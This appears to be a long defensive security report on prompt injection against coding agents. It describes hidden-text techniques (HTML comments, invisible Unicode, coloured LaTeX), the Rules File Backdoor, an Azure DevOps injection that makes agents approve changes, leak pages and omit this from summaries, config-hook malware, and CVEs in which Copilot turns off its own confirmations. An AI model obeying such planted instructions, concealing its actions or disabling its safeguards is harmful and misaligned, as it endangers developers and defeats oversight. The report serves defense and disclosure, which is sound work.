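The success rates in all three studies come from fixed texts that nobody reworded after a failed attempt, but real attackers can try again. One attacker in the census filed the same request twice, disguising its characters the second time to get past filters. In their January 2026 survey, Maloyan and Namiot write that attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defenses when attackers adapt. They ran no tests of their own and credit the evidence to *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025).

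The survey's figures do not match that source. Maloyan and Namiot list attack success rates of 78% to 93% against six products and methods for detecting injected instructions. They give 89% for the detector PIGuard, where Nasr and colleagues reported 71%, and 78% for Google's Model Armor, where the original figure was above 90%. Nasr and colleagues did not test two of the six, TaskTracker and a method labelled "Instruction Det." Maloyan and Namiot also misreport AIShellJack, naming data theft as the most successful kind of attack when it was the least successful.

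The original paper still supports the survey's general point. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They used search programs, a model trained by trial and error, and a competition with more than 500 participants, and overcame most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, obeyed 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of those adapted to it. The competitors eventually beat every challenge. One successful text presented the hostile task as a required step before the user's request, much like the files in AIShellJack and the skill study.

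These results apply only loosely to coding agents. Some tests concerned jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules, and most tests of injected instructions used agents that handled things like calendars and workplace messages. The attackers also got a lot of feedback, including the detector's confidence in its verdict. A stranger attacking a GitHub project sees much less, but can copy a public project's workflow and practise on it in private. The tested models were also older. Anthropic reports that its newest models resisted all 720 attempts in auto mode, which suggests that resistance has improved. Even so, a model's perfect score against 43 old attacks is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who keeps trying.

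### What a project can infer about its own risk

A prominent project with a public triage agent should expect attacks. Google's gemini-cli received four between March and August 2026, counting only hidden ones. Microsoft's agent-framework received three in July, and OpenAI's codex received two on consecutive days in April. If an agent had Luna's 19% chance of obeying each attack, at least one of four attacks would be more likely than not to succeed. Any of the four more resistant models would probably have resisted all four, so the choice of model affects these projects' security even for a routine job like labelling.

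For most small projects, a hidden attack in an issue is very unlikely. At the average rate, a project with 1,000 issues, pull requests and comments a year would receive one about every 3,300 years. That average understates the risk to projects that attackers have a reason to choose, and they have reasons other than popularity. Of the 25 attacked repositories that still existed in November 2026, 12 had fewer than ten stars. Four of those belonged to the account that filed the bait issues, but most of the others were personal projects whose owners use coding agents. Kings_Herald, which had no stars, was a target because its agent built whatever players asked for. Any small project that lets an agent act on strangers' requests is exposed in the same way.

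A small project without such an agent is probably at more risk from the files its developers import. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 98,380 skills from public registries, in which researchers confirmed 157 as malicious. That is about one in 630, or roughly 5,000 times the rate of hidden attacks in issues, pull requests and comments. The two studies used different methods, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with the experiments, in which agents were much more likely to obey a file they had loaded as guidance than a stranger's bug report. A developer on such a project has more reason to read a skill before installing it than to search every new issue for hidden comments.

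## Reviewing comments and text that people cannot see

Reading a skill file or an issue before an agent does is a good precaution only if the reviewer sees everything the agent will receive. People write issues, comments and READMEs in Markdown, a simple formatting notation, and GitHub converts it into a web page. In issue 28575, the attack was in text that the web page left out.

### Four ways of hiding text

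The simplest way to hide text is to put it in an HTML comment, which GitHub displays only inside a code block, where all text appears as typed. HTML comments need no special characters, and templates and bots already add many harmless ones to GitHub, so a hostile one does not stand out.

Unicode includes many characters with no visible shape. Its Tags block has an invisible counterpart for each English letter, digit and punctuation mark, so an author can write whole sentences that readers cannot see. Zero-width characters can encode a message in binary. Variation selectors, which normally choose between two forms of a symbol, can also carry data. Bidirectional controls, meant for mixing languages such as Arabic and English, can make text appear on screen in a different order from the one in the file.

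GitHub also displays mathematical formulas written in LaTeX, a notation that lets the author choose the text colour. White text in a formula is invisible on a white background, though presumably not on a dark one. Finally, CSS, the language that styles web pages, can hide a passage or shrink it to nothing. GitHub removes this styling, but package registries, documentation sites and the previews in code editors may apply it. Text in a README can therefore be visible on GitHub but hidden on the site where people download the software.

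Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories for all four techniques.

| Technique | Where it hides text | READMEs containing it | READMEs using it to address an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | GitHub and other sites | 88,983 | 105 |
| CSS | Registries, documentation sites and editor previews, but not GitHub | 14,275 | 1 |
| Invisible Unicode | GitHub and other sites | 1,777 | 1 |
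| Background-coloured formulas | Pages that display LaTeX | 29 | 0 |

HTML comments accounted for 105 of the 107 READMEs with hidden text for agents. The researchers decoded the invisible Unicode by hand and found that nearly all of it had an innocent purpose, such as choosing the form of an emoji or spelling Persian correctly. Some repositories contained demonstrations of hidden messages. Only one README used invisible Unicode to instruct a visiting agent, which was to praise every commit by a certain contributor and keep the request confidential.

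### The Rules File Backdoor

Earlier research had paid more attention to invisible Unicode than to any other way of hiding text from people. On 18 March 2025, the firm Pillar Security disclosed a prominent example, an attack that Karliner (2025) named the Rules File Backdoor in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*.

The researchers wrote an instruction file for Cursor that looked like harmless advice on writing web pages. They also used invisible characters in the file to tell the model to add a script from an attacker's website and not to mention it, and they presented the addition as a security requirement. When they asked Cursor for a simple web page, the finished page loaded the script, and Cursor's reply did not mention it. The same attack worked in GitHub Copilot.

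The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but Karliner gives no success rate, and the models of early 2025 are now old. The script was visible in the finished page, so a developer who read the generated code could have found it. Pillar Security recommends reading such code with special attention to links to outside resources and unusual imports.

Public collections of instruction files accept contributions through pull requests, and the invisible characters did not appear on the GitHub page where maintainers approve changes. Even a careful maintainer could have accepted the file without being able to see the attack. The hidden message would often have survived in other people's copies of the repository.

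Cursor decided on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to that after seeing a fuller demonstration. GitHub answered on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, however, GitHub began to display a warning when a file on its website contains hidden Unicode text. The warning helps reviewers who look at the file there, but not developers who download the project and let an agent load the file. It also does not cover HTML comments.

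Invisible text can also spread by accident. Pillar Security's article lists a guide to Unicode tags among its references. Invisible characters after the guide's title in that list encode an instruction for an AI reader to print emoji and tell a joke about getting hacked. Someone may have copied these characters along with the title.

The census may understate the importance of invisible Unicode because it searched READMEs and not instruction files, where the technique has a particular advantage. GitHub normally shows pull request reviewers the changed lines as raw text, which reveals an HTML comment but not a message in Tags characters. In an issue, which people read as a formatted page, an HTML comment is enough to hide a message. An attacker therefore has a reason to use Unicode mainly against files that somebody will review line by line, and the census cannot show how often this happens.

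### A review procedure

A reviewer should begin with the raw text of anything an outsider has submitted. For a changed file, this means reading the changed lines instead of a formatted preview. For an issue or comment, a maintainer can open the text for editing or fetch it through GitHub's API. The reviewer should read to the end, even if the text opens with a believable report. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, 39 of them in issues, and the attackers typically added the hostile text after a short bug report or typo correction.

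Raw text still doesn't reveal invisible characters, so the next step is to scan for them with software. A scanner can flag Tags characters, runs of zero-width characters, bidirectional controls and clusters of variation selectors. Their presence alone means little in a project with emoji or Persian text, so the scanner should also decode what it finds. A readable sentence in the decoded text is stronger evidence of a hidden message. Long coded strings in hidden text are also worth decoding, because ordinary characters can conceal a message too. The README that told language models to buy "BETA tokens" held the instruction inside an HTML comment as a string of hexadecimal digits, a code using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F.

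The reviewer then needs to set aside the project's own hidden text. Many projects put advice to contributors in HTML comments in their issue and pull request templates. GitHub copies the whole template into each new submission, so an outsider's issue may contain hidden text that the project wrote. In the census, 7,890 (60%) of the 13,141 items that had passed two rounds of screening by language models contained only template text.

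Nakibly and Babo compared each hidden passage with every version of a project's templates since August 2025, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. They accepted a match if the two passages were the same, if one contained the other and the shorter was at least half as long, or if they shared at least 85% of their combined distinct words (a Jaccard similarity of 0.85 or more).

These loose rules suit a census meant to work out who wrote the text, but they are unsafe as a defence. An attacker could copy a template's comment, add an instruction of the same length inside it, and still get a match. Under the 85% rule, a template of 40 distinct words could gain seven new ones and still match. The census would have discarded such an attack as template text, which is one more reason to treat its count as a lower bound. A project checking for attacks should set aside only exact copies and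 read whatever an outsider has added. Text that fails to match isn't necessarily an attack, because some projects keep templates in places that GitHub does not recognise. Nakibly and Babo had to trace those by hand.

Anyone who opens a file can see its code comments, so reviewing them takes judgement more than software. Comments ordinarily explain the code, so a reviewer should question one that tells its reader to run a command, fetch a page, skip a check or treat the change as already approved, especially if it mentions an agent or one of its tools. Requests for secrecy are another useful sign. Hidden text in Google's adk-python project told the triage agent not to mention its instructions in any output, and an attack on a small golf website was labelled as an internal task for Claude Code that the user should not see. Such signs are not conclusive. A contributor to pandas-stubs, for example,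 hid a harmless plan for an agent under a heading that called it invisible to human reviewers.

Once a reviewer confirms that somebody planted an instruction, the last step is to delete it. Closing the issue leaves the text readable, and 34 of the 43 attacks in the census were still intact in November 2026. If the visible bug report is genuine, a maintainer can delete the hidden part and leave the rest. A correction to an instruction file reaches only people who update, so those who have already copied the project need a warning.

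Deleting injected text protects agents that would otherwise read it later, but it comes too late for a triage agent that starts when the issue opens. That agent may start seconds after the attacker posts the text, and only software can check the text that quickly.

### How accurate automated detection is

Searching for phrases that attackers use, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, can return mostly false positives, and it misses attacks in other words or other languages. Nakibly and Babo compiled 3,721 such phrases and searched for them in one month of GitHub's issues, pull requests and comments. After they removed the output of AI review tools and anything written by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. In 53 of the false positives, the phrase was ordinary English, such as "return exactly". Another 29 were security reports or discussions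 that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of attack-detection software. Most of the rest were notices against AI, checklists and games.

Searching for hidden text worked better, partly because it does not depend on wording. A program without any AI model can extract HTML comments at about 4,300 items per second on a laptop. But hidden text is common. Even after the program discarded the routine markers of known bots, 3.4% of the items contained some, so the researchers still needed a way to tell which was hostile.

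The language model GPT-5.6 Luna screened every item with hidden text, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra rechecked the items Luna flagged. After the template check, 1,019 items were labelled "attack", and human reviewers found that 32 of them were attacks. Of the others, 830 fell outside the census's four categories, which excluded things like notes to people and owners' tests of their own agents. Another 101 were messages that projects use to coordinate their own agents, and their commanding tone resembles that of an attack. The models also gave milder labels to 11 real attacks, so they correctly labelled 32 of the 43 known attacks, or 74%. The true share is probably lower, because nobody reviewed the items the models discarded.

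A project could expect somewhat better results on its own issues. The models in the census saw only an item's title and hidden text, and the first was instructed to flag anything doubtful. A project's own detector could also use the visible report, the author's history and the project's usual practices. It would still be reading text from an attacker, who may try to influence its verdict. To guard against this, the researchers marked the text as data, removed imitations of those marks, and told the screening models never to follow instructions in the text.

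Much of the difficulty comes from the rarity of attacks. Let *p* be the share of items that contain an attack, *t* the share of attacks that a detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. The number of false alarms for each attack caught is

(1 − *p*) × *f* / (*p* × *t*).

In the census, *p* was about one in 3.3 million. At that rate, a detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless items would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each attack. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than about one item in 3.3 million. The whole screening process in the census, including the template check, wrongly labelled about seven items per million as attacks. This error rate is more than 100 times lower than 0.1%, but the process still produced 31 false alarms for each attack it labelled correctly.

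These figures matter most to a company that scans all of GitHub. A project with 1,000 new items a year would get one false alarm from the 0.1% detector, which is no great burden. A popular project with four attacks among 20,000 items would get about 20 false alarms, or five for each attack. Detection is therefore more practical for a single project than the average rate suggests, particularly if the project attracts attackers.

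The harm from false alarms also depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person must investigate each one, false alarms take up attention and may lead people to ignore alarms in general. If the software only withholds the hidden passage from the agent, most false alarms do little harm. But then the project may not need a detector, since it could withhold hidden text from every item.

### Removing all hidden text or only that of outsiders

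When Nakibly and Babo tested this idea in their replay by removing the HTML comments, Luna obeyed none of the attacks. The filter could hardly have failed, because every attack in the test was in an HTML comment, and actions that a model also took without the comment did not count as obedience. The test does show that the hidden text, not the visible report, caused Luna's behaviour. Removing the comments also let Opus and Sonnet answer most of the items on which they had returned nothing.

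GitHub already filters hidden comments out of what its Copilot cloud agent reads. But such a filter also removes useful messages. Nakibly and Babo found 178 projects that use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents. In one, aidevops, several agents look for issues to work on. To claim an issue, an agent posts a hidden comment with its name, the time and a random code, waits eight seconds, and rereads the thread. The agent with the earliest claim gets the issue, and the others look elsewhere. In another project, Chained, a hidden marker determines which of several specialised agents will receive an issue. The filter would also remove hidden notices that keep contributors' agents from filling in parts of a form that a person should complete.

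Removing hidden comments need not break all the coordination that relies on them. A conventional script reads the marker in 533 of the 1,519 cases of coordination, and an AI model reads it in the other 986. A project could let its scripts read the raw text and give its models a version without hidden comments. Only the markers that a model must read would need an exception.

The markers are also easy to forge. An outsider who posted a false claim in aidevops might keep every agent away from an issue if the agents do not check who posted it. The most valuable markers to forge would be those that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a decision to bypass a check, and the census found 47 of them in ten projects. Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the programs that read these markers check who posted them, and they found no attack that copied a marker in actual use. However, the opportunity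 is growing, as the rate of these coordination messages in new issues and pull requests rose fivefold between June and September 2026.

Filtering by author, which Nakibly and Babo recommend, would remove only outsiders' hidden text. GitHub labels each author by their relationship with the project, such as owner, member, collaborator or contributor. However, it labels a member of an organisation as a contributor if that person keeps the membership private. Contributors wrote 299 of the coordination messages, about a fifth, so a filter that kept only messages from owners, members, collaborators and bots would have removed them. Trusting all contributors would be risky, since an outsider can easily become one by getting a small correction accepted, although none of the known attackers in the census had done this. A list of named accounts is safer, if somebody keeps it up to date.

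The filter also has to suit the agent's owner, who may not own the repository. Repository owners posted 13 of the 43 attacks, including the 11 bait issues aimed at other people's agents. A visiting agent whose filter allowed hidden text from the repository's owner would have accepted them.

A trusted account can also pass on a stranger's words. In Kings_Herald, the Discord game, a bot files players' requests as issues. A filter that accepted everything from the project's bot would have kept the request for a secret million points. Templates cause the opposite problem by putting the project's own words in an outsider's pull request, so a filter by author should also keep exact copies of template text.

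For decisions that grant permission, Nakibly and Babo prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check's status. This works only if no agent that reads outsiders' text can set it. In the replay, Luna applied labels for several attackers.

### The Azure DevOps finding

Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security demonstrated an attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects, in a disclosure published on 21 July 2026. The attack shows how much a filter's protection depends on whom it trusts. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security company Secure.com, describes the steps.

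Someone with access to one project opens a pull request with an HTML comment in its description. The web page does not display the comment, but Azure DevOps returns it word for word to programs. A colleague, often a more senior one with access to other projects, asks a coding agent to review the change. The agent fetches the description through Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, which acts with the colleague's credentials.

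In the demonstration, the hidden comment contained instructions for the agent to approve the pull request, start a software release in another project, open a confidential page there, post its contents where the attacker could read them, and leave all this out of its summary. The agent followed all of them. Rosales confirmed the attack with Copilot CLI and Claude Code, though *Invisible Ink* gives no success rate.

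Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which places marks around untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The MCP server applied it to wiki pages and the output of automated jobs, but not to pull request descriptions. Microsoft acknowledged the report but had not released a fix when Manifold published it. Marking descriptions too would probably help, but a model can still misjudge marked text.

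Secure.com recommends searching for HTML comments, which would have found the attack before the agent read it. A filter by author might not have removed it, because the attacker was a legitimate user of the project. In a company, where most pull requests come from colleagues, it is safer to remove hidden comments from every description unless a known tool depends on them. A reviewer should not rely on an agent's own summary as evidence that nothing unusual happened. The record of the tools used would have shown the agent working in a second project while reviewing a single change.

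### Harmful requests in plain sight

Every method so far, apart from reading code comments, looks for a difference between what a person sees and what an agent receives. An attacker can avoid all of these by putting the instruction in visible text. The census found the Kings_Herald request because it was in hidden text, but the request was worded like an ordinary feature request with an extra benefit for the player. If it had been posted openly, the agent would have received the same instruction, and a search for hidden text would have missed it.

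A maintainer might have noticed a visible request for a million points. But an attacker could instead request something that sounds useful, such as a debugging option that also reveals other users' data. The text would contain no order to an agent, no mention of its tools and no request for secrecy. The reviewer would have to understand what the feature would do and who would benefit to recognise the harm.

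Reviewers have a second chance to catch such a request when they compare the finished code with what the project is meant to do. The Kings_Herald attacker anticipated this too, and suggested that the agent encode the name of the player who was to receive the points, so that a reviewer would see a meaningless string of characters instead.

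## Restricting who can change the agent's configuration

Anyone can post a harmful request in an issue, but an outsider cannot change a project's files unless a maintainer merges the change. A project can therefore protect its agent configuration by requiring specific people to approve changes to certain files. The maintainers first need to identify those files, some of which seem to have little to do with agents.

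### Files that steer an agent or start a program

The attackers behind the Miasma worm, malware that affected 121 repositories, used several of these files at once. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* examines one of their commits, which they disguised as a routine update by GitHub's automation. Of the six files it touched, one was a program that steals passwords and cloud-service keys, and the other five were meant to start it. Two of them contained hooks that ran the program when someone began a session in Claude Code or Gemini CLI. A task for the editor VS Code ran it when someone opened the folder, and an altered test command ran it whenever a person or an automated workflow tested the project. According to SafeDep, Cursor offered no suitable hook, so the attackers wrote a rule in plain English that presented the program as a required part of project setup.

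Of the five files, only the Cursor rule needed a model to follow it. All five were short and looked like ordinary tooling. GitHub's code search would not have found the program itself, because at 4.3 megabytes it was too large to index.

The table below combines SafeDep's list of risky files with those of OWASP and Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026).

| Kind of file | Examples | What a hostile change can do |
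|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `.cursor/rules/`, `.github/copilot-instructions.md` | Persuade the agent to run a command or write insecure code |
| Agent settings and hooks | `.claude/settings.json`, `.gemini/settings.json` | Run a command at the start of a session, or change which programs and servers the agent uses |
| Tool connections | `.mcp.json`, `.codex/config.toml` | Start a program on the developer's computer as a local MCP server |
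| Editor settings | `.vscode/settings.json`, `.vscode/tasks.json` | Turn off requests for confirmation, or run a command when the folder opens |
| Development-container files | `.devcontainer/` | Run commands while the editor sets up the closed environment for the project |
| Workflow definitions | `.github/workflows/` | Run commands on the hosting platform, often with access to the project's passwords |
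| Package and build scripts | `package.json`, `composer.json`, `Gemfile` | Run commands when someone installs or tests the software |

Any such list will become incomplete as new tools add new files. SafeDep suggests judging an unfamiliar file by what event makes a tool read it, what safeguards apply between that event and a command running, and whether the file format can contain commands. Package scripts are risky by these criteria because they run without the developer's confirmation.

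A project also has to protect whatever these files refer to. A hook may run a script stored elsewhere in the project, and a `CLAUDE.md` may import the README. An attacker who can edit the script can change what the hook does without editing the hook itself.

### Naming owners and enforcing their approval

On GitHub, maintainers name code owners in a file called `CODEOWNERS`. Each line pairs a file pattern with the people or teams responsible for matching files. A short version for an imaginary organisation might look like this:

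```
*                @example-org/developers
AGENTS.md        @example-org/agent-config
CLAUDE.md        @example-org/agent-config
.cursorrules     @example-org/agent-config
.mcp.json        @example-org/agent-config
.cursor/         @example-org/agent-config
.claude/         @example-org/agent-config
.gemini/         @example-org/agent-config
.codex/          @example-org/agent-config
.vscode/         @example-org/agent-config
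.devcontainer/   @example-org/agent-config
/.github/        @example-org/agent-config
```

A pattern with no leading slash, such as `CLAUDE.md`, matches files in every folder, which matters because Claude Code also loads instruction files from subfolders. The last line covers the workflow definitions and Copilot's instruction file. It also covers `CODEOWNERS` itself, if the project keeps the file in `.github`, as GitHub's *About code owners* recommends. The example leaves out `package.json`, which developers change often for ordinary reasons. Adding it would give more protection but also mean more waiting.

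Small mistakes can switch off this protection without anyone noticing. If several patterns match a file, GitHub uses the last one, so if a colleague adds a line at the bottom assigning all `.md` files to the documentation team, that team also becomes the owner of `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the named team has lost write access. GitHub highlights the syntax errors, but someone has to open the file there to see them. Patterns are also case-sensitive, while many developers' computers ignore case in file names. A file called `Claude.md` would not match the rule above, yet an agent on a Mac might open it when looking for `CLAUDE.md`.

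A `CODEOWNERS` file by itself only makes GitHub request a review. To require approval, an administrator opens the repository's settings, chooses "Branches", and adds a protection rule for the main branch, as GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule* explains. The rule should require pull requests with at least one approval and have "Require review from Code Owners" turned on.

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes three further settings that close gaps in the rule. The first cancels existing approvals when someone changes the pull request. The second requires someone other than its author to approve the latest change. The third, "Do not allow bypassing the above settings", applies the rule to administrators, who are otherwise exempt.

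Approval from one code owner is enough, even if the line names several. An organisation that wants two people to check its hooks can use a ruleset, GitHub's newer alternative to branch protection rules. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, an administrator can require up to ten approvals from a particular team for particular files. A ruleset can also reject any push that changes listed paths, unless the person pushing is on a list of exceptions. This is stricter than protecting the main branch because it keeps hostile configuration off every other branch too. However, push restrictions are available only for private and internal repositories on paid team plans, which excludes public projects, where exposure to outsiders is greatest.

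### Following a malicious pull request

Suppose an outsider opens a pull request that fixes how a program displays dates. The same pull request adds a start-up hook to `.claude/settings.json` and deletes the `CODEOWNERS` line that covers `.claude/`.

The deletion has no effect before the merge, because GitHub reads `CODEOWNERS` from the branch that the pull request would change, not from the outsider's branch. GitHub therefore requests reviews from both teams. A developer approves the date fix, but GitHub blocks the merge until someone from the configuration team also approves. The reviewer from that team asks why a date fix needs a hook.

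The outsider apologises, restores the deleted line, and replaces the hook with one that only formats the code. The owner approves the pull request. The outsider then pushes another commit that brings back the original command. If the project cancels outdated approvals, the pull request is blocked again. Otherwise, the approval stands and a maintainer may merge a hook that no owner has read.

The attack could still succeed if an exempt administrator merged the change without waiting, or if the owner approved the hook without opening the script it runs. It could also succeed before any merge if a maintainer downloaded the outsider's branch to test the date fix and started Claude Code there. SafeDep notes that Claude Code does not ask again when a new hook appears in a folder the user has already trusted, whereas Gemini CLI warns the user when a hook's command changes. A careful maintainer would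 therefore read the configuration changes on GitHub before downloading the branch.

### Keeping agents from approving or bypassing

The rule assumes that approval comes from a person, which is no longer certain. Copilot normally leaves comments, but since 1 September 2026 administrators have been able to count its approval toward the number a project requires, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain paths. It is unclear from GitHub's announcement whether Copilot's approval could also satisfy a code-owner rule. A project that turns the feature on should not let Copilot approve changes to any path in the table.

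Qodo's *GitHub Copilot code review* reports that Copilot takes its review instructions from the pull request's own branch. If so, an outsider could rewrite those instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. This would be the opposite of how GitHub treats `CODEOWNERS`, which it reads from the base branch. Qodo sells a competing review tool, but a maintainer can test its claim with a harmless change.

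A bot account in the team that owns the configuration might be able to approve changes to it. Administrators can also add GitHub Apps, the usual form for such bots, to a ruleset's list of exceptions. Neither the team nor the list should include an account that an agent controls.

GitHub applies two restrictions to pull requests that Copilot writes. The person who asked Copilot for the change can approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval toward the required number, so a developer cannot have Copilot write a change and then meet the review requirement alone. By default, a person must also approve automated workflows before they run on Copilot's changes, since Copilot may have edited the workflows. Administrators have been able to remove this workflow restriction since March 2026. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says the approval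 slows down testing, but GitHub also warns that without it, unreviewed code might gain write access to the repository.

### When an agent edits its own settings

Branch protection takes effect when a change reaches GitHub, but a setting on a developer's computer can take effect as soon as an agent saves the file. A 2025 post on a security blog, Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, demonstrated the danger with a flaw now known as CVE-2025-53773. (CVE numbers identify publicly reported security flaws.)

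Copilot in VS Code asked the user before running a command, but it could create and edit project files without asking. One of those files, `.vscode/settings.json`, could hold a setting that turned off all confirmation requests. A researcher planted an instruction in a source file and asked Copilot about that file. Copilot added the setting, which took effect at once, and then ran the researcher's command without asking. In the first demonstration the command only opened a calculator, but in a later one Copilot downloaded malware that gave the researcher remote control of the computer. Writing the instruction in invisible text also worked, though less reliably.

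The confirmation step gave little protection because Copilot could switch it off using a permission it already had. Code owner review could not have helped, because the attack needed no commit.

Microsoft received the report on 29 June 2025 and released a fix that August. The vulnerability database GCVE lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. In a November 2025 social media post collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* page, a researcher said that they had bypassed the fix and that Microsoft had released another fix, for CVE-2025-64660.

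Protecting that one setting would not have been enough. The blog's researcher found that Copilot could also write VS Code tasks and add MCP servers. If a developer uses several agents, one might also change another's settings to let it run commands without asking the developer first.

A stronger defence is to make all agent configuration read-only to the agent, either by running the agent in a container that can read the configuration files but not write to them, or by running it under a separate user account without write permission. A rule that only restricts the agent's editing tool is weaker, because the agent may still be able to change files through a command shell. Marking a file as read-only is also weak if the agent's account owns the file, because the agent could reverse the change.

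The protection has to cover files that do not exist yet. In the attack on Copilot, the injected instruction worked even if the project had no settings file, because Copilot created one. Developers should therefore create any missing configuration folders themselves and make each entire folder read-only.

The developer's personal settings need protecting as well. Tenable describes malware that searches a computer for coding agents and adds a hook to each one that reruns the malware at the start of every session. Running the agent in a container that cannot reach those settings prevents such malware from adding hooks to them, even if the agent is tricked into running it.

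Read-only configuration is slightly less convenient. The agent can still suggest improvements to `AGENTS.md`, but a person has to make the edits outside the session.

### Repositories that belong to someone else

A project's ownership rules protect the people who work on it from outsiders, but they don't protect a developer who opens an attacker's repository, because the attacker chooses its code owners. Datadog cites the Contagious Interview campaign, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download a project and trust it. A VS Code task then ran the attackers' code.

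Developers in this position depend on the trust prompt, which many agents and editors show when someone first opens an unfamiliar folder. The prompt is useful only if it appears before anything in the folder can run and the user understands what answering yes will allow. Researchers have found agents failing on both counts.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. In the first, the trust prompt warned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", which suggested that it would ask again. Instead, a start-up hook ran as soon as the user accepted. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

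The second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, let an attacker's code run before the user had answered the trust prompt. Claude Code normally asked before starting MCP servers that a project listed, but the project's own settings could approve those servers in advance. The researchers listed a server whose start command opened a calculator, and the calculator appeared on top of the unanswered prompt. GCVE (2025) gives 1.0.111 as the first fixed version.

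The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's Anthropic API key, which identifies the user and lets Anthropic bill them for requests. A project setting could redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server, and Claude Code sent some requests, with the key attached, before the user answered the prompt. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by making Claude Code send nothing until the user accepts.

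SafeDep associates the last two flaws with Miasma's Claude Code hook, but installing the fixes would not disable that hook, because Claude Code runs it by design after the user accepts the trust prompt.

Cursor's command-line agent had a similar flaw, which Manifold Security disclosed in August 2026. It let a cloned repository run commands before the trust prompt, and outside the sandbox even when the user had turned the sandbox on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor fixed the early execution within three days but published no security notice, so users who rely on such notices to decide when to update would not have known about it.

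### What a project can do once the user trusts it

Datadog asked in August 2026 what could still run automatically in a trusted project if the agent guarded its hooks well. Codex was a good test because, since version 0.129.0, it has skipped each project hook until the user reviews its exact definition. Any change to the definition requires a new review, but this does not cover changes to the contents of a script that the hook runs.

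Datadog avoided the check by using an MCP server instead of a hook. Codex also starts the local MCP servers listed in a trusted project's `.codex/config.toml`, and it did so without a second review. The attacker's program ran as soon as the project opened, even if neither the user nor the model used the server.

Datadog changed a Claude Code project setting that controls where the computer looks for programs. Claude Code runs Git at start-up to learn the state of the repository, and the changed setting made it run a fake Git program stored in the project. The fake program ran the attacker's code and then passed the command to the real Git, so the session continued normally.

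Many other settings can have such effects, and Datadog argues that any list of forbidden settings "will always be incomplete". It advises developers to treat trusting a project the same as running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that contains no passwords. Datadog is testing a product that monitors coding agents, but developers can follow this advice without it.

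Automated workflows need more care because there may be nobody present to answer a trust prompt. SafeDep says that Claude Code skips the trust check when it runs without an interactive session. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes an attack that required one keypress on a developer's computer and none on an automated runner.

### Git's local settings

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a flaw involving Git's configuration file `.git/config`. In this file, a user can set `core.fsmonitor` to name a helper program that Git calls to find changed files faster. Each copy of a repository has its own `.git/config`, which Git never records in a commit, so the file cannot appear in a pull request and no code owner can approve or reject it.

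Many coding agents run Git in the background when they open a folder, to check the current branch and which files have changed. Git then starts any program named in the relevant setting of the folder's `.git` config. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws of this kind in seven agents. The attacker's program ran outside the agent's sandbox with the user's permissions, without any action by the model or request for approval. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user accepted the trust prompt.

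Cloning a hostile repository in the usual way is safe from this attack, because Git does not copy the source repository's local settings. The victim has to receive the folder as files, for example in a zip archive or on a USB stick. That makes the attack much less likely, though consultants and job applicants do receive projects this way. They can protect themselves by asking for a URL to clone, or by deleting the `.git` folder before opening the project, though this also deletes the project's history.

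VS Code fixed this problem in 2021 by running no Git commands until the user trusts the folder, as paddo (2026) recounts in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*. Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code in November 2025, but Manifold found the old behavior again in a version from June 2026. The later fix removes the dangerous setting from individual Git commands. In paddo's view this is fragile, because every new feature that runs Git needs the same treatment, and a cloud review feature did not get it. OpenAI's experience supports this view, since it had to publish separate CVEs for three Git settings that could run a program in Codex. Waiting until the user trusts the folder is simpler and covers settings that nobody has thought of yet.

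The table gives the latest status that these sources report for each flaw.

| Flaw | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent turns off its own confirmations (CVE-2025-53773) | Copilot in Visual Studio 2022 | Fixed in 17.14.12, with a reported second fix in November 2025 |
| MCP server starts before trust (CVE-2025-59536) | Claude Code | Fixed in 1.0.111 |
| Key sent before trust (CVE-2026-21852) | Claude Code | Fixed on 28 December 2025 |
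| Cloned project runs commands before trust | Cursor's command-line agent | Fixed in July 2026 |
| Git's local settings | goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Git's local settings | Codex CLI | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Git's local settings | Codex Desktop | Fixed in 26.519.22136 (macOS) and 26.519.21041 (Windows) |
| Git's local settings | Cursor | Fixed, with no public notice that paddo could find |
| Git's local settings, at start-up | Claude Code | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
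| Git's local settings, in cloud review | Claude Code | Open in 2.1.252 on 1 September 2026 |
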